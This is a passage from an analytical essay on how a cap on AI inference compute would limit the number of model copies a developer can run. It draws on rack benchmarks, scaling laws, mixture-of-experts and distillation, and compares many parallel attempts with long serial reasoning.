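The formula also shows why a limit on arithmetic affects throughput before it affects speed. Suppose a regulator could halve the rack's FLOP/s without changing its memory. Arithmetic would then take 3b milliseconds, and the rack would be full at about 350 users. A lone user would still get 1,150 tokens per second, and each of the 350 would get about 960. But the rack's maximum total output would halve to 333,000 tokens per second. In practice, a cap on installed capacity would force the operator to switch off whole racks. The remaining racks could serve their users as fast as before,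 so the loss would again be in throughput.

### What real racks deliver

Real racks don't reach the speeds in the table, because the formula assumes perfect hardware and ignores network latency. Epoch corrected the formula with data from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, a public collection of inference benchmarks. It fitted three corrections to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. In the best fit, the chips achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and every token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also covers the time data takes to travel between chips.

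Epoch AI estimates that one rack, with these corrections and speculative decoding, writes 400,000 tokens per second. (Some of the article's intermediate figures are inconsistent. For example, it gives the throughput before correction as both 610,000 and 640,000.) Epoch sets a minimum of 35 tokens per second per user, roughly what several large providers deliver. At that minimum speed, the rack would serve about 11,400 users. This is far more than 870, because slow memory and fixed delays leave more idle time for other users' arithmetic.

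Epoch's estimate of 400,000 is an extrapolation, since the runs with the highest throughput used far fewer chips than a full rack. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, chips from the same kind of rack served requests of almost exactly the same size as Epoch's in April 2026. With 4 streams, each chip processed 231 tokens per second and each user received 141. With 4,096 streams, each chip processed 12,576 and each user received 36. The totals per chip must include input, because 4 users at 141 tokens per second receive far less than the chips processed. Only about a ninth of each total is therefore output, so at the higher throughput 72 chips would produce roughly 100,000 output tokens per second, a quarter of Epoch's estimate. These runs didn't use speculative decoding, which Epoch estimates would raise throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2, but that would still bring them to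 at most about half of Epoch's estimate.

MLCommons, the industry body behind the MLPerf benchmarks, published a comparable result in November 2026 for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that in this test, 5 simultaneous requests received 161 tokens per second each, and 1,536 received 32 each. Total output rose about 61-fold, from 804 to 48,929 tokens per second. Nine in ten requests got their first token within 0.2 seconds in the small batch and within 9.2 seconds in the large one. So real users lose more speed in a full batch than the one third in Epoch's idealized version, but batching still greatly increases total output.

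### How many streams fit under 10^20 FLOP/s

If the cap counts installed capacity at 4-bit precision, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows about 139 of these racks, or 10,000 chips. Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of them by the end of 2025. At Epoch's calibrated throughput, 139 racks generate 56 million tokens per second, enough for 1.6 million streams at 35 tokens per second each. At the throughput SemiAnalysis measured in April, they generate 14 million tokens per second, enough for 400,000 streams at the same speed.

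In the earlier example, a capacity cap allowed 2.5 million copies, which ran faster and had three times as many active parameters. The difference comes mainly from input. In Epoch's workload, a copy reads eight tokens for each one it writes, so the 139 racks read about 450 million tokens per second while writing 56 million.

A cap on operations performed allows more streams. Each output token requires processing nine tokens, which takes 5.8 × 10^11 FLOP at 2 FLOP for each of 32 billion active parameters. Attention raises the total to roughly 7.5 × 10^11 FLOP. A cap of 10^20 FLOP per second therefore allows about 130 million output tokens per second, or 3.8 million streams, though the developer needs about 330 racks to run them. Rejected drafts from speculative decoding would lower the number of streams somewhat.

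Both counts depend on 4-bit arithmetic, the capacity count most directly. These chips' peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about a quarter of their 4-bit peak. If the law rated chips by their 16-bit speed but let developers calculate in 4 bits, the capacity cap would allow four times as many racks, for a total of 6.3 million streams.

| How the cap counts | Output tokens per second | Streams at 35 tokens per second |
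|---|---|---|
| Installed 4-bit capacity, throughput measured by SemiAnalysis | 14 million | 400,000 |
| Installed 4-bit capacity, throughput estimated by Epoch | 56 million | 1.6 million |
| Operations performed | 130 million | 3.8 million |
| Installed 16-bit capacity, throughput estimated by Epoch | 220 million | 6.3 million |

A developer who couldn't use 4-bit arithmetic would get much less throughput from the same chips. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* compares two versions of the model on the B200, both of which store the weights in 4 bits. The version that also uses the chip's 4-bit arithmetic units peaks at about 3,900 tokens per second per chip, while the other peaks at about 1,800.

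Under a capacity cap, the number of streams also falls steeply if each has to run faster. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* reports 8,980 tokens per second per GB200 chip, again including input, when each user gets 64 tokens per second, but only 733 when each user gets 141. For 10,000 chips, that is about 160,000 streams at the slower speed and 6,000 at the faster one. The tiling rule predicts that this speedup would cut the number of copies by about two thirds, but the benchmark implies a cut of 96%. With ordinary serving software, a capacity cap therefore limits a large, fast fleet much more than the rule suggests.

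### Room in memory

Every copy also needs memory for its KV cache, and a cap on FLOP/s doesn't limit memory. Epoch's rack has 13.4 terabytes, of which the weights take up half a terabyte. A user with 8,000 tokens of text needs about 280 megabytes, so the rack has room for about 46,000 users, four times as many as it can serve at 35 tokens per second.

The spare memory matters because an agent often pauses while a test runs or a web page loads. During the pause it uses no arithmetic, but its cache has to be stored so that the agent can resume without rereading everything. If agents spend three quarters of their time waiting, the arithmetic for 1.6 million running streams can support 6.4 million agents, and their caches would just about fill the memory of all 139 racks.

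Longer texts fill a rack's memory quickly. At 128,000 tokens, each copy of Kimi K2.6 needs 4.5 gigabytes, so a rack can hold only about 2,900 copies. Operators can get around this by moving the caches of long agent sessions to ordinary server memory and solid-state drives, as SemiAnalysis described in August 2026. A cap on inference compute doesn't restrict server memory or drives either.

Extra memory can also reduce arithmetic by keeping earlier text in a cache. Epoch's model treats each request as new, so the rack has to process all 8,000 input tokens. But an agent's next request mostly repeats its earlier text. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis replays for its AgentX benchmark, more than 95% of the input is already in the cache. At 95%, a copy would process about 400 new input tokens for every 1,000 it writes, so the arithmetic with the weights would cover 1.4 tokens per output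 token instead of nine. Under a cap on operations performed, a developer could use the savings to run more copies, given enough chips and memory.

Better memory can also raise the number of copies that run under a capacity cap. The GB300, the GB200's successor, has 50% more memory per chip and 50% more 4-bit FLOP/s. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times the GB200's throughput. It attributes the gain to a serving setup that doesn't fit in the GB200's memory.

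*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes rating chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as their FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) uses this index to estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Each installed FLOP/s could therefore support, on average, about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. At that pace, a regulator would have to cut a capacity cap by more than 40% every year to hold the number of copies steady.

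## Which model size gets the most out of a capped rate?

Under the same cap and at the same speed per copy, a developer can run only a tenth as many copies of a model with ten times as many active parameters. The larger model also has a lower top speed, which the square root rule puts at about a third of the smaller model's for dense models. A developer gains from the larger model only if one of its tokens is worth more than ten from the smaller one.

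### What extra parameters buy

Developers predict the benefit of a larger model with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 models. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team built with it:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict every next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

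Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fit the data poorly, partly because the original fitting program stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the data points from a graph and fitted the formula again:

**L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658**

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a training budget fixes the product of the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D. With the new constants, loss for a given budget is lowest at around 20 training tokens per parameter.

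A developer with 10^27 FLOP for training, Aguirre's limit on total computation, could train a model with 2.9 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The same compute could instead train a model a tenth the size on ten times the data.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.9 trillion | 0.29 trillion |
| Training tokens | 58 trillion | 577 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.022 | 0.050 |
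| Loss from limited data | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Total loss | 1.859 | 1.875 |
| Copies at 50 tokens per second under 10^20 FLOP/s | 350,000 | 3.5 million |

The small model has 40% more of the loss that training can remove than the large model does. Their total losses are close because most of each is the irreducible 1.8172. The large model gives the correct next token a probability of 15.6% (a geometric average), and the small one gives it 15.3%. According to the formula, a developer could match the small model's loss with a 1.1-trillion-parameter model at the standard ratio, using about 15% of the training compute. Choosing the small model therefore loses most of the benefit of a large training budget, but the cap allows nearly four times as many copies of it as of the 1.1-trillion-parameter model.

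These figures are rough because the example extrapolates more than a hundredfold in both model size and training data from the original runs, which stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The formula in *Skaling* (2026) usually extrapolates with smaller errors than the Chinchilla form.

A developer might also struggle to find 577 trillion tokens of good text. SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5, a large open model, on 28.5 trillion, about a twentieth as many. The law also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of training. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that xAI reportedly used about as much compute on it as on pretraining for Grok 4 (Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). The small model's lower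 compute per token would help there too, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate huge amounts of text.

### Training smaller models for longer

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, include that cost. For a target loss, they look for the model size and amount of training data that minimize

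**6ND + 2NT**

where T is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime. The more tokens it will process, the more a developer saves by making N smaller and training for longer. For example, a developer who wants the quality of a standard 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10^13 tokens should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. This cuts total compute by 28%.

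A rate cap affects the best model size in the same way as higher demand. Suppose the cap makes inference so scarce that the developer would give up λ FLOP of training to save one FLOP of inference. The sum to minimize becomes 6ND + λ(2NT), which equals 6ND + 2N(λT). The developer should therefore train the model that an uncapped developer would train to serve λ times as many tokens. If λ is 10, a capped developer who expects to serve 10^12 tokens should train the 13.6-billion-parameter model from the last example.

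With the refitted Chinchilla constants, we can work out how far a developer could shrink the 2.9-trillion-parameter model without raising its loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Copies at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.0 × 10^27 | 350,000 |
| 1.4 trillion | 163 trillion | 1.4 × 10^27 | 690,000 |
| 0.96 trillion | 480 trillion | 2.8 × 10^27 | 1.0 million |
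| 0.72 trillion | 1,800 trillion | 7.9 × 10^27 | 1.4 million |

Halving the model's size doubles the number of copies and takes only 40% more training compute. Shrinking it further takes steeply more compute, and below about 0.48 trillion parameters no amount of data lets the smaller model match the large one, because the loss from limited size alone exceeds the large model's total avoidable loss. If a law caps only the rate of inference, a developer can roughly double or triple the number of equally good copies by training a smaller model for longer. A separate limit of 10^27 FLOP on training would rule out every row except the top one.

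Sardana and colleagues tested whether very long training works. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling even then, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs predicts. With the constants they fitted to all their runs, the gap between the large and small models in the 10^27 FLOP example is about 0.07 instead of 0.016. This suggests that the first table makes the small model look better than it is, though the correction is imprecise because their models were far smaller than those in the example.

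Aguirre's plan caps training and inference separately. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied a similar arrangement in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, with one budget for training and another for answering each question. Smaller models could make more attempts with the same inference budget. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, their best small model had 37 million parameters and was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter. It could make about 27 attempts, and at least one was right 49.9% of the time. The best model trained at the standard ratio of tokens to parameters had 455 million parameters, could make only about two attempts, and scored 27.3%.

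The small, heavily trained models did best on all eight tasks. But every model in the study had fewer than a billion parameters. The scoring also gives credit if any attempt is right, which assumes that someone can pick out the right one without extra work.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts in a layer and routes each token to 16 of them, plus 2 that every token uses. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that 3.7% of Kimi K3's parameters are active for each token.

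Inactive parameters don't count toward a cap on arithmetic. The next table gives the sizes of some current open models and their scores on a general capability index, from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. The last column is the number of copies that could each write 50 tokens per second under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on operations performed, ignoring attention and the compute used to read input.

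| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 341 | 9.6 million |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 318 | 10.5 million |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 327 | 20 million |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 323 | 25 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 324 | 63 million |
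| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 6 billion | 320 | 167 million |

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Qwen3.8 are at opposite ends of the size range, but Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores slightly higher with a sixteenth of the arithmetic per token. It also previews a newer architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, nor does it account for how many tokens each model needs per task. Still, it shows how much a developer can change the number of copies while staying in the same band of scores.

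DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also does less arithmetic per token when reading than when writing. SemiAnalysis lists 8 billion active parameters during prefill and 16 billion during decode. An agent that reads much more than it writes would therefore use much less of the cap than if every token used 16 billion parameters.

More controlled comparisons also favor these sparse designs. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, estimated how much compute 19 open models used per question on five mathematics and science tests. The mixture-of-experts models were consistently more accurate than dense ones that used similar compute. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) finds that they also beat dense models with the same number of active parameters on a test of specialist knowledge. A Qwen3.5 model with 17 billion active parameters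 out of 397 billion scored 43% on that test, while one with 10 billion out of 122 billion scored 39%. The larger model would allow about 40% fewer copies under the cap.

Sparsity also has drawbacks. The extra memory and reading time don't count toward a cap on operations performed, but under a cap on installed capacity, waiting for the reads wastes some of the developer's allowance. More sparsity isn't always better either, because the best level depends on the training budget and the total number of parameters. Mixtures of experts also "overfit more to repeated data" (from the subtitle of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, 2026), which matters for a developer who has run out of new text and wants to train for longer.

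### Learning from a larger model

Distillation also puts more ability into fewer active parameters. A small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large "teacher" gives to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token that came next in the text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that distillation beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will train many students, up to a compute level that grows with the size of the student. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, training the student directly works better.

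A developer could train a model too large to run widely under the cap, use it as a teacher, and run millions of copies of its students. The teacher's arithmetic is part of the students' training, so it cancels out of Aguirre's Inference Compute Rate, but it would still count toward the total-computation limit.

Partly because of these methods, the cost of running a model of a given quality keeps falling. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used 2025 prices of open models to estimate that inference efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, after trying to remove the effects of hardware and competition. Only some of this improvement comes from doing less arithmetic per token. The rest comes from better use of memory and similar gains, which don't lower the count under a cap on operations performed. But if the active parameters needed for a given quality fell by even a factor of three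 a year, the number of equally able copies that could run under a fixed cap would triple every year.

### A small model that reasons for longer

A developer can also use the cheaper tokens of a small model to give each problem more of them. A model a tenth the size can write ten times as many tokens per task and still finish as many tasks per second. (This ignores attention, which adds relatively more to the cost of a small model when the text gets long.)

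Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied trade-offs between training and inference compute in 2023, before reasoning models. They compared five techniques, including larger models, repeated attempts and step-by-step reasoning. As MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* summarizes it, their rule of thumb is that 10 to 100 times as much inference compute can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. They thought the trade could go much further on tasks where answers can be checked easily and reliably, with a million times as much inference compute making up for a thousandfold cut in training compute.

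Under a rate cap, that trade is usually a bad one, because it saves training compute but uses more inference compute, which the cap limits. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example from reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300, about a fourteenth as many. If both followed the standard ratio, the weaker models would have about a third as many parameters, so they would still use roughly 4.5 times as much inference compute for the same score.

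The best-known direct comparison is more favorable to small models, at least on easy questions. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on high-school competition mathematics. The larger model answered once, while the smaller one could revise its answers or search among possible solution steps, with a trained verifier to score them.

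To make the comparison fair, Snell and colleagues gave both models the same total compute for training and inference. Suppose the small model takes X FLOP to train and Y FLOP to answer every question once. A model M times larger, trained on the same data, takes M(X + Y). If the small model spends cY on inference instead, its total is X + cY. Setting the totals equal, with X = 6ND for training and Y = 2NT for inference, gives

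**c = M + 3(M − 1)/R**

where R is the number of inference tokens divided by the number of training tokens. With M = 14 and R = 0.16, the small model gets about 258 times its usual inference compute. At R = 0.79, it gets 63 times, and at R = 22, only 16 times.

When R was low, the small model generally did better on easy and medium questions. On the hardest questions, extra computation helped very little, and the larger model was the better choice. At R = 22, the small model kept its advantage only on easier questions.

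A rate cap limits only inference compute, so the training compute that a small model saves doesn't count in its favor. In the formula, this means R goes to infinity and c falls to 14. The results at R = 22 are therefore the closest to a capped developer's situation, and they are the least favorable to the small model. Even these results may overstate how well the small model would do. Snell and colleagues chose the best strategy for each question based on its difficulty, which they estimated from 2,048 attempts without counting the compute used, and they gave the larger model no extra computation.

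### Current reasoning models

Since then, developers have trained models, including small ones, to reason at length. *Exstill* (2026) cites Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, which scores 55.9 on graduate-level science with reasoning switched on and 41.7 with it off. Prucs and colleagues found that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched ones with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, while using less compute in total. These gains eventually leveled off, sooner on easy tests than on hard ones. Nearly all the models used more compute on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. Under a cap, a developer who lets small models reason without a limit would therefore use much of the available compute on problems the models can't solve.

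A larger model may need fewer tokens to solve a problem, which offsets some of the extra compute it uses per token. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives this from a theoretical model in which the best reasoning length shrinks as the language model becomes more capable. If a model ten times the size needs a third as many tokens, each task uses only 3.3 times as much of the capped compute.

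In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues gave five cheap reasoning models up to two or four times the usual token budget and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. The results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were as follows.

| Type of task | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with extra budget | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
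| Competition mathematics (60 tasks) | 46 | 52 | 57 |
| Programming (100) | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| Tasks in simulated apps (160) | 78 | 82 | 148 |
| Command-line tasks (30) | 3 | 3 | 13 |

(Opus would also have solved 99 of the programming problems if the test environment had included a common software library.)

Extra attempts reliably helped only in programming, because there the models could test their programs on examples that came with each problem. With two attempts, GLM-5 solved 81 problems instead of 66. But Flash solved 99 on its first attempt, so a developer with access to Flash would gain nothing by giving GLM-5 more compute.

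In mathematics, the model with cheaper tokens cost more per problem. At peak prices, Flash's best result cost $0.176 per problem, while Opus cost $0.103. Nearly all of this pays for output tokens, at $1.20 per million for Flash and $20 for Opus, which implies that Flash wrote about 147,000 tokens per problem and Opus only about 5,000. Flash has 16 billion active parameters. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Opus, but it would need about 450 billion active parameters to use as much arithmetic per problem as Flash. If Opus is smaller than that, it would solve more problems than Flash while using less of the cap.

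On the app and command-line tasks, extra computation didn't improve the cheap models' average score. An agent can't always undo its actions, so Yang and colleagues had the models compare plans before acting, or review their work along the way. The reviews lowered Flash's score on the app tasks from 78 to 55. Some of the other models often failed to produce a usable plan, so these results don't show how well the method would work with more reliable software.

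Developers now offer reasoning effort as a setting, and turning it up doesn't always help much. Artificial Analysis gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 319 points at high effort and 324 at maximum. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study of agents in which higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and test.

A small model does have one advantage under a cap, because a developer can adjust how long it reasons on each task. Ord points out that a developer can spend a thousand times more inference on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple one, whereas a larger model uses more compute on every task. A developer with mostly easy tasks can run a small model briefly on those and use long reasoning only on the few that need it.

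### When a larger model is the better buy

If a verifier can recognize a correct answer, the expected compute per solution is the compute per attempt divided by the chance of success. At the same number of tokens per attempt, a model a tenth the size uses less of the capped compute per solution as long as its success rate is more than a tenth of the larger model's. Small models easily meet this condition on routine programming. But if the small model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the large one succeeds once in five, the small model uses 20 times as much compute per solution. The larger model also had the advantage on Snell's hardest questions.

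Without a verifier, extra attempts may not help even when the success rate is fairly high, because nobody knows which attempt to keep. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests how well agents organize scattered information into a coherent hierarchy, a task with no simple check for whether a result is good. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, high reasoning effort used 12% more tokens and lowered the score by 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error. Combining three runs tripled token use and changed the score by at most half a point. Choosing the best of the three runs by comparing them with the reference answer would have added 4.5 points, but an agent doing real work has no reference answer.

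A similar problem arises in writing software tests, where the aim is to catch bugs that nobody has found yet. On *TestSuiteBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5 for $10.56, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 19.3 for $0.03. A developer could run Luna about 350 times for the price of one Opus run, but would then need a way to tell which test suite was best. GPT-6 Astra scored 50.1 for $2.18, so the most expensive model isn't necessarily the best buy either.

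A larger model can also get more out of extra computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it may produce better and more varied candidate answers and judge its own work more accurately. For an open-ended task such as planning a research project, a capped developer may therefore do better by giving each copy of a large model time to reason than by running ten times as many copies of a small one.

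## When does one long line of reasoning beat many separate attempts?

A developer with a million tokens to use on one hard problem can let a single copy reason for the whole million. Or the developer can have a hundred copies make separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each, then pick one answer. The total arithmetic is about the same, except for attention, which takes more computation per token in a long text. At 50 tokens per second, the single copy takes five and a half hours and the hundred copies take 200 seconds.

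Separate attempts work well if a short attempt has some chance of success and the developer can recognize a correct answer. A long chain of reasoning works better when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

### The odds of at least one success

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Researchers call the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k:

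**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If p is 0.1, seven attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and 44 give a 99% chance. If p is one in a million, a million attempts give only a 63% chance, and reaching 99% takes 4.6 million. For small p, reaching 99% takes about 4.6/p attempts.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average p for a whole set of problems can be very misleading. If p is 0.2 for half the problems and zero for the rest, the average is 0.1. Putting that average into the formula gives a 99% success rate after 44 attempts, but 44 attempts would solve only about half of the problems.

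*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, on real problem sets with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, coverage of a set of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, coverage of SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

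If every software issue had had a 15.9% chance per attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Coverage rises more slowly because some problems are much harder than others. Brown and colleagues found that it often follows

**coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)**

where a and b are negative constants fitted to the data. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite results would reach only about 65% at 1,000 attempts. Some problems stay out of reach altogether. None of the models in the Pythia family, which are small and saw little code in training, solved a single competitive programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. As *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) puts it, once the easy problems are exhausted, each new one often takes exponentially more compute.

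### Choosing among the answers

Coverage is only useful if someone can find the correct attempt. Proof checkers do this almost perfectly for formal proofs, and test suites do it fairly well for programs. However, Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results on the same code. In their programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions known to be correct.

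If there is no verifier, a developer can use majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among the attempts. The correct answer can win with only 30% of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. Wrong answers tend to scatter because there are usually many ways to go wrong.

Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose 30% of attempts give the right answer, 40% make the same mistake, and the rest give various other wrong answers. A single attempt is right 30% of the time. A vote among a hundred attempts is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among a thousand is almost never right. With a verifier, 13 attempts would give a 99% chance of success on the same problem.

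This is roughly why voting stalled in Brown and colleagues' experiments. On a set of mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried choosing an answer by voting, with a reward model (a separate model that scores answers) and with a combination of the two. All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts, and the largest gain in accuracy between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

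The rare correct answers mostly came from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers on grade-school problems, and more than 90% were sound. A better verifier could therefore have used the reasoning to help identify correct answers.

Models from 2025 and 2026 still fail to choose some of the correct answers they generate. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-Next wrote three answers to each of 60 competition mathematics problems and then chose one. At least one answer was correct for 38 problems, but the model chose a correct answer for only 30. GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 of 100 programming problems but submitted a correct one for only 55. Choosing the program that passed the most examples printed with each problem would have raised that to 87.

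Much of the loss in programming occurred because the models often failed to choose a program. The five models' own choices gave 376 correct programs out of 500. Keeping the first available program whenever a model failed to choose raised this to 437, and using the printed examples raised it to 453. In mathematics, where there were no such examples, a model's judgment did about as well as voting, with 186 correct against 182 out of 292. Judging takes extra tokens, which count toward a rate cap, while voting takes none.

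### Problems that need many steps in a row

A transformer puts each token through a fixed number of layers (80 in Llama 3 70B), which limits how many dependent steps it can do in one pass. To do more, it has to write down an intermediate result, which the next pass can use from the first layer onward. A chain of 10,000 tokens can therefore go through 800,000 layers one after another. A hundred separate chains of that length do a hundred times as much arithmetic, but none can use another's results, so the longest possible sequence of steps is still 800,000 layers.

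Repeated squaring needs such a sequence. Starting from 3, each step squares the current number, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, which gives 9, 12, 6, 13, 8, 18, 2. Shortcuts exist when the divisor is a prime number like 23. But if it is the product of two large secret primes, nobody knows a way to get the thousandth result much faster than by doing a thousand squarings in a row. By contrast, many workers can add a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on.

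In the squaring problem, a copy with enough tokens for only 500 of the thousand steps has to guess the final result. If the divisor has 300 digits, the guess has about a 10^−300 chance of being right, so by the pass@k formula, no feasible number of separate attempts would help.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this kind of task. With the intermediate results written out, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring, which was hard to learn without them. When the task was to follow five objects through a long series of rearrangements, accuracy without intermediate results was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of the five at random.

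Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer of fixed depth can evaluate any circuit of T logic gates by writing about T tokens. Each token records the output of one gate, and the model looks up earlier outputs when a later gate needs them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a slightly modified transformer gains from chains of different lengths. If the number of reasoning tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and updates a fixed-size memory. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

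These are results about what a long chain can do. It is much harder to prove that nothing shorter would work, and most such claims depend on unproved conjectures:

- The squaring example depends on an assumption from cryptography. Li and colleagues used prime divisors below 1,000 in their experiment, which don't meet its conditions.
- To show that a transformer can't follow the five objects without a chain, Li and colleagues assume that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Nearly all experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.
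- Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call a problem inherently serial if parallel processors can't solve it in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length. They assume that some polynomial-time problems are of this kind.

Without a chain of reasoning, a transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of bits can't tell whether a long enough string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. This limit doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. With a chain, the transformer can easily solve the problem by keeping a running tally.

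Liu and colleagues hypothesize that mathematical questions, the motion of many interacting bodies and decisions that build on earlier decisions are inherently serial. They add that this applies only to the general case. A parallel method may handle most of the instances that people care about, or give a good enough approximate answer. Some problems are also too hard for a long chain, because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially. So the theory doesn't determine how long a chain a particular engineering or research task needs.

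### A task where short chains fail

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) built a task to measure the trade-off directly. The model is given a shuffled list of the links in a network made of two separate pieces, and must identify which of two target points is connected to a starting point.

In the simplest version, each piece is a single path of length L. Mirtaheri and colleagues analyze a simplified reasoner that can look up the neighbors of one point at a time. It always finds the answer with L − 1 lookups, but with half as many or slightly fewer, it is right exactly half the time. A majority vote among a million such reasoners would also be right half the time.

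In a harder version, the path has a series of junctions, and the solver has to guess which way to go at each. With d junctions, the chance of guessing the shortest route is 1 in 3 × 4^(d−1), or 1 in 768 when d is 5. By the pass@k formula, a 99% chance of finding it would take about 3,500 attempts. A small transformer trained to write only shortest routes failed in a single attempt on almost every network of this size. Another, trained to explore, back up from dead ends and keep going, solved them all with one longer chain.

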